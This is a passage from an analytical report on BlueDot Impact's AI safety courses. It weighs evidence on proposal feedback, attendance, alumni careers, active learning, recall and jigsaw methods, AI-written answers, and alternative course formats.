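| Rated high-quality | 49% | 60% |
| Communication | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Relevance | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Research quality | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Total score | 12.5 | 12.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. A rough calculation from the submission rates gives a 95% range from a loss of 24 percentage points to a gain of 10. BlueDot had expected at least a small improvement, and the feedback took a lot of staff time, so it concluded that it should either stop giving this feedback or change it substantially.

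BlueDot suggested three explanations but has tested none of them. Participants may already have had enough feedback from their peers and facilitators. The comments dealt with people's ideas, while a beginner's success may depend more on having the time and skills to carry them out. Criticism at the start may have discouraged some people.

The experiment tested feedback on proposals, so it doesn't directly show whether pre-session exercises work, but it does weaken some of the other evidence. In the interviews, participants had worried that nobody had told them whether their project idea was good. They wanted feedback and the staff thought it would help, but it didn't improve the projects. Participants also liked teach-swap-explain and the proposal template, but their approval is no more reliable as evidence that these helped.

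### The comparison with open online courses

Jones compares the March figures with those of ordinary online courses, where 2% to 15% of people typically complete an eight-week course and 1% to 8% complete a 12-week one. The 74% attendance at the last learning session is far higher than these completion rates.

Anyone can enrol on most open courses in a minute, and many people do so only to look around. BlueDot's participants had to apply, be selected and then confirm their place by submitting the times when they were free. These steps removed most of the casual applicants, and 93% of those who confirmed a place attended their first meeting. BlueDot has remained selective. In April 2026, it wrote that it rejected more than half of the applicants to AGI Strategy and about 75% of those to its course on governing frontier AI, and that it looked for people who were already taking action.

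The measures also differ, since completing an open course usually means finishing its assignments, while the 74% is the share of participants who came to one particular meeting. The closest equivalent at BlueDot is probably the 36% who submitted a project. BlueDot's participants also had a facilitator and several peers expecting them each week, which would encourage them to attend even if they only discussed the readings. The estimated 44% on the 2023 course was already about three times the top of the range for open courses. The comparison may show that small, selective groups keep people coming, but it cannot separate the effect of the exercises from that of the group.

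Jones also mentions university tutorials, which are closer in form and have attendance of roughly 30% to 60%. But students can often skip a tutorial and still pass the exam, so they have different reasons to come.

### Careers after the course

BlueDot wants more people to do useful work on AI risk, which attendance measures only very indirectly. In May 2024 it published a study of outcomes for people on its 2022 alignment course, for which it had 450 applicants and made 342 offers. It estimated from the applications that 18 of the 342 (5%) were working on AI safety when it accepted them. It then searched their LinkedIn profiles and websites, surveyed them in January 2024, and counted 123 working on AI safety roughly full-time. BlueDot reports this as 37%, though 123 of 342 is 36%.

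Many of the 105 newcomers would probably have entered the field anyway. Eighty-five had already said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot claims only that the course helped them do so sooner or better. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. These 20 are about 6% of the people BlueDot accepted, much lower than the headline figure.

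Even this estimate depends on how BlueDot interpreted people's plans and survey answers. Interest in AI safety grew quickly between 2022 and 2024, and some people without plans may have entered the field by other routes. The study does not include outcomes for the 108 applicants who did not get an offer. Those outcomes could have provided a rough comparison, although BlueDot had presumably accepted the applicants it thought most promising.

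The study is also not evidence for the 2024 format, because it followed people who took the course in 2022. BlueDot describes the 2022 curriculum as "a static list of resources" with a few open-ended discussion prompts, which is fair except that it leaves out Ngo's weekly exercises. BlueDot expected its newer courses to affect careers more. The 2022 results cannot test that prediction, but they do suggest that many career changes can follow a course that has no timed activities.

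The outcomes BlueDot advertises in 2026 are broader. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute among the places where alumni work. Its Technical AI Safety page says that "100s" of the people it has trained are now working on making AI go well. If that means fewer than a thousand, it is under 10% of the total, but this share is not comparable with the 36% for the 2022 course, because many recent participants have had only months to change jobs, the courses are shorter, and "working on making AI go well" may not mean the same as working full-time on AI safety.

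## Arguments for and against the change

BlueDot did not test its new tasks against open discussion, and most of the outside evidence on such tasks comes from schools and universities. Experiments there support some parts of the format, especially recalling a text and writing about it. They give less support to having beginners teach each other, and some researchers argue that beginners need explanations more than tasks.

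### Active learning compared with lectures

The broadest evidence comes from studies of active learning, in which students solve, write, explain or discuss instead of only listening. *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) combined 225 studies comparing it with lecturing in undergraduate courses. Students in the active courses scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on exams and other tests, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 68th percentile of a lecture class. The average failure rate, which usually included withdrawals, was 21.8% in active courses and 33.8% in lecture courses. The gain in test scores was largest in classes of up to 50 students. In the 16 studies with the strongest controls, where researchers assigned students to a format at random or had them try both, the gain was 0.51 standard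 deviations, about the same as the overall figure.

Freeman and colleagues compared active learning with lectures, which BlueDot hardly ever used. They counted class discussion as active learning, so BlueDot's 2021 sessions would have qualified. The gain they found, 0.47 standard deviations, is a reason to prefer either of BlueDot's formats to a lecture, but it doesn't show that moving from discussion to exercises and group activities helps.

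Freeman and colleagues also could not tell whether more activity is better or which kinds work best, because too few studies reported the details. Some courses spent only 10% to 15% of class time on quiz questions, while others had dropped lectures completely. Freeman and colleagues suggested that researchers compare kinds of active learning with each other instead of with lectures, which is the test BlueDot would need.

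In process oriented guided inquiry learning, small teams work through structured questions with an instructor's help, much as BlueDot's cohorts work through timed activities. A 2017 meta-analysis, *Process oriented guided inquiry learning (POGIL®) marginally effects student achievement measures*, found an average gain over lectures of 0.29. That is smaller than the 0.47 gain over lectures for active learning in general, though failure rates fell by about as much in both cases.

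### Recall, writing and explaining

Experiments on particular tasks are more useful for judging BlueDot's design. In *Retrieval Practice Produces More Learning than Elaborative Studying with Concept Mapping* (2011), Karpicke and Blunt gave 80 students a 276-word text about sea otters. One group read it once and another read it four times. A third group read it and then, with the text in front of them, drew a concept map, which is a diagram linking its ideas. The fourth read it, wrote down everything they could remember, then did both again. The mapping and recall groups spent the same amount of time. A week later, on a test that included inference questions, the recall group scored 67% and the mapping group scored 45%. Mapping was not significantly better than rereading.

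In a second experiment, 120 students each used both methods on different texts, and 84% did better on the text they had recalled. The advantage remained even when the final test was to draw a concept map.

Concept mapping is also an active task, so Karpicke and Blunt concluded that you can't tell how much people will learn from a task just because it is active. Writing a BlueDot exercise with the readings open in other tabs is closer to concept mapping than to recall. In several short steps of the 2024 sessions, participants had to work from memory, and these steps may have taught more per minute than the longer exercise at home. But unlike the students in the experiment, participants usually had no time to reread and try again. Their material, a week of technical papers, was also much harder than the experiment's page about sea otters.

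Writing seems to help people learn partly because it makes them recall what they read. In *Cognitive Processes in Writing-to-Learn* (Peters, 2025), 116 participants read a text and then either wrote about it from memory or only thought about what they would write. Two days later, those who had written did better on short-answer questions. In another of Peters's experiments, with 78 students, comprehension was no different whether they wrote an essay or listed what they remembered. Peters attributes this to recall, which both tasks involved.

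*The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined 56 experiments with school pupils and found that writing improved learning by a modest average of 0.30 standard deviations. BlueDot's participants are mostly adults writing half a page or more of argument, so the gain may be larger or smaller for them.

Explaining something can also show people that they overestimated how well they understood it. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. Peters's participants rated their knowledge of the text lower after writing about it, and their ratings fell more than those of participants who had only thought about it. BlueDot's participants described the same experience when they had to discuss a reading.

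Somebody still has to help participants with what they don't understand. A participant who finds out at home that they cannot explain what a reward model does can ask about it at the start of the session, but one who finds out during the last activity may leave still confused.

Writing can also develop understanding, as well as reveal gaps in it. Peters had 40 students read two texts and then either combine them in an essay or list what they remembered. Those who wrote lists became less confident in their knowledge, while those who wrote essays did not. Peters interprets this as a sign that the essay writers developed their understanding while writing. BlueDot's writing-to-learn exercises resemble the essay task, since participants often need several resources to reach a conclusion.

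### Preparing for a partner

People may also prepare better when somebody is waiting for their work. In the 2024 interviews, participants told BlueDot Impact that they finished the readings out of commitment to their cohort or to the staff, who had obviously put a lot of effort into the course. Most said that learning in a group was one reason they continued. One interviewee who already had AI safety experience had studied the old curriculum alone and wished they had started with the facilitated course.

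Open discussion also creates some of this commitment, as it did for the readings in 2021, but the new format added a reason to do the exercises. The pressure can also encourage people to look prepared when they are not. *Development of a self-report instrument for measuring in-class student engagement*, a 2018 study of pharmacy students, identified pretending to engage as a significant problem in classes built around activities. Students who only pretend gain nothing from the task. Pretending is probably harder in teach-swap-explain, where a partner asks questions, than in a conversation among eight people.

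Among classroom techniques, teach-swap-explain is most like the jigsaw method. A teacher divides a topic into pieces, and each pupil in a group studies one. Pupils with the same piece meet to work out how to explain it, then return to their original groups and teach it to the others.

The evidence for jigsaw is weak. *Do jigsaw classrooms improve learning outcomes?* (Stanczak, Darnon and colleagues, 2022) reports five randomised experiments with sixth-grade pupils, the first with 252 children. The researchers compared jigsaw with individual work or ordinary teaching on the same material, and looked for a gain of 0.40 standard deviations. Neither the separate experiments nor the combined results showed the improvement they expected. *Learning With Jigsaw*, a systematic review of 69 studies from 1978 to 2022, describes the evidence as scant and mixed.

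BlueDot's participants are older than these pupils and chose to take the course, so they may teach each other better. But the jigsaw pupils could correct their explanations with others who had studied the same piece, while BlueDot's participants usually prepare alone. If they misunderstand their topic, they first explain it to someone who has not studied it.

Adults in an online graduate course may be a better comparison. *Do active learning techniques promote higher academic performance*, a 2025 study of an online anatomy course, found that exam results were generally the same with and without active learning, but that students scored significantly higher on the topics they had taught. If this also holds for teach-swap-explain, participants will remember their own topic well and gain less from their partner's. That matters little when each person studies a different example of an AI system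 going wrong, because any example can illustrate the general point. It is a bigger problem if everyone needs to understand every proposal for supervising AI systems and each person has studied only one.

### Whether beginners need more explanation

The best-known objection to open tasks for beginners comes from Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*. They argue that working memory can hold only a few new pieces of information at once. Experts can draw on long-term memory, but beginners have to search for a solution while keeping track of unfamiliar ideas, which leaves less capacity for learning. Beginners therefore do better with direct explanations and worked examples, which show each step of a solution. This advantage shrinks as they learn more.

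Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn replied in 2007 that Kirschner and colleagues had wrongly grouped problem-based and inquiry learning with unguided discovery. They argued that teachers using these methods break up difficult tasks, ask guiding questions and explain things when students need it. This support reduces the load on working memory while students still do the reasoning.

BlueDot's format is closer to this guided version than to unguided discovery, since participants read explanations first and then do the tasks in short steps. BlueDot also advises people who have not thought seriously about the risks of advanced AI to take a two-hour, self-paced introduction first (Ang, 2026, *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?*). Its more specialised course on governing frontier AI requires AGI Strategy or an equivalent background.

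The objection is strongest for technical topics. Interviewees in 2024 found the sessions on human feedback and interpretability especially difficult, and people confused inner with outer alignment. If both people in a pair misunderstood these ideas, they could get stuck. Guessing the cause of a problem with RLHF is also hard for someone who is still unsure how it works.

Open discussion would not necessarily help a confused beginner either, because five people who have misunderstood a paper can mislead each other as easily as two. But in a whole-group discussion, the facilitator hears the mistake and can correct it straight away. For the hardest ideas, BlueDot could have the facilitator work through an example before participants split into pairs. Some participants also asked for a BlueDot explainer for every week, and one found it very helpful to send the facilitator questions before each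 session.

### What people feel they have learned

Participants' opinions are a poor way to settle these disagreements. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (2019), Deslauriers and colleagues assigned introductory university physics students to an active class or a lecture on the same content. Students in the active class scored higher on the test but felt they had learned less. A smooth lecture can make difficult material seem easy, and working through a problem makes people notice what they can't do.

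The gap doesn't always go in that direction. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, found that medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. It suggests that these students may have been better at judging their own learning because they had already finished a degree and a year of medical school. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* (2021) found that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. *Transforming a Large-Enrollment Neuroscience Course With Active Learning* (2026) found that average ratings hardly differed between the lecture and active versions of the course.

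Students can also learn more from a class without being more satisfied with it. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) randomly assigned tutorial groups either to take part in an experiment and analyse their own data, or to hear about the experiment and analyse ready-made data. The hands-on version was associated with higher knowledge and confidence but not higher satisfaction, although only 39 students filled in the questionnaire.

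Students are not very good at predicting which study methods will work. Those in Karpicke and Blunt's first experiment expected to remember the most after repeated reading and the least after practising recall, but the opposite happened. BlueDot's participants may therefore be wrong when they praise teach-swap-explain, and the few who found the sessions repetitive may have learned a lot from the repetition. Ratings still help show whether people will come back next week, which matters in a voluntary course.

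### Time, facilitators and AI-written answers

University teachers who avoid active learning often say that it takes too much class time from the content, according to *Use of a specific set of learner-centered evidence-based teaching practices* (2026). BlueDot faces this problem both in sessions and in participants' preparation at home, where a writing-to-learn exercise can take a sixth to a half of the time. Courses that keep more of both content and exercises need more time from participants. AI Safety Montréal's *Frontier AI Governance course*, which follows BlueDot's curriculum, requires four to five hours of reading and exercises each week, followed by a three-hour meeting.

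Karpicke and Blunt's results are a partial answer, since students who spent the time on recall remembered more than those who spent it on concept mapping. But the experiment measured memory for one text. A BlueDot participant who skips the exercise could learn something new from a different paper, and the experiment didn't test whether that would be worth more than remembering the first paper better. That probably depends on the participant's goal. Someone who wants to explain one method properly should practise it, but a participant choosing between areas of work may prefer to read widely.

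The format's success also depends on the people running it. Freeman and colleagues note that the instructors in their studies had volunteered to use active learning, and that reluctant instructors might get smaller gains. In BlueDot's 2024 interviews, some participants described sessions where neither the facilitator nor the cohort followed the instructions. Others valued facilitators who gave people time to think, called on those who had been quiet, and asked whether a company's claim was true. One person with a disability found it hard to type in the shared document and speak at the same time.

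Video calls may make exercises and group activities harder. University biology instructors in *Am I Teaching into the Void?* (2026) mostly rated their experience of active learning lower online than in person, although they thought it helped students in both settings.

A newer problem with the exercises is that participants can ask an AI model for a good half-page argument and paste it into the course website within a minute. Their partner in the session then has something to read, but they have skipped the recall and reasoning the exercise was for. BlueDot gives no grades, so participants have one less reason to do this, but the expectation that everyone should arrive prepared may still encourage it.

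*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, which suggests that the effect of AI on learning depends on the type of help it gives. Students who used an ordinary GPT-4 chat while practising mathematics did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Another group used a version designed to give hints and withhold answers. Their practice scores improved even more, and they largely avoided the harm on the exam. The figures may not apply to arguments about AI risk, because mathematics problems have correct answers, but a participant who lets a model write the argument misses the practice in a similar way.

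Session activities offer some protection against AI-written answers, because a participant who has to explain a topic without notes and answer a partner's questions cannot rely on a text they have barely read. Steps done from memory are therefore more valuable than they were in 2021, when good AI-written answers were not available. Asking participants to mark the parts they are unsure about could also help, because a partner can start with those.

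### Other ways to run a course

Having participants read during sessions avoids the problem of people arriving unprepared. A list of curricula from the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023), a charity that supports local groups, includes a version of the original AI safety course in which participants do all the readings during a weekly two-hour session. The student group MIT AI Alignment assigns no work outside the meetings of its eight-week course, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). Small sections meet weekly with experienced teaching assistants to cover topics from machine learning to AI governance.

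Everyone in such a group has just read the same text, so partners can check each other's explanations against it. The group could also easily copy Karpicke and Blunt's method, with participants reading for ten minutes, writing what they remember, then reading again. However, the group covers less. BlueDot's core resources for a week can take more than two hours, which would fill the whole meeting. Participants also lose the freedom to read when and how it suits them. One of BlueDot's interviewees said this freedom had helped them take the course with a disability.

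Lens Academy, another provider of AI safety courses, keeps the reading at home but has participants recall the material right after reading it. *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant's account, describes a six-week introductory course that draws most of its reading from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. After each chapter, participants spend a few minutes writing down everything they can remember without looking back. They then note what confused them and which claims they doubted, and answer questions by explaining or evaluating an argument. An AI tutor comments on their reasoning, and each participant has a partner who checks every week that they have done the work. The cohort also meets for a weekly discussion.

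This is closer to the recall experiments than BlueDot's usual exercise is. The tutor could also help where two beginners are stuck, but only if its explanations are right, and the AI models that BlueDot's participants used in 2024 sometimes gave wrong ones. Models have improved greatly since then, but a beginner still cannot easily spot the remaining errors. The participant was enthusiastic and said that expecting to recall each chapter made them read more carefully. That is one person's impression, and they already thought AI safety was important.

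BlueDot Impact has itself tried a much more intensive format. Its *Context Week* brought 24 people, some new to AI safety and others already working in the field, to Berkeley, California, from 31 August to 3 September 2026. They read primary sources, discussed them in small groups and debated from assigned positions. They also wrote about futures they would like to see, compared strategies for dealing with advanced AI, and drafted memos about their career options, with feedback and one-to-one conversations. A week later, BlueDot Impact described the event as an experiment in helping people understand AI safety and decide how to contribute.

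Assigned positions solve a problem from the 2024 voting activities, where partners sometimes agreed about everything. People who have to defend the other side must work out why a reasonable person would hold that view, as a participant suggested in 2021. A residential week makes it easier to protect time for reading and to find an expert when a group is stuck. But people have to travel and take four days off, and they have less time to forget, reread and try again between sessions than they would over several weeks. With 24 participants and so many activities, it would also be hard to tell how much the debates or the writing contributed.
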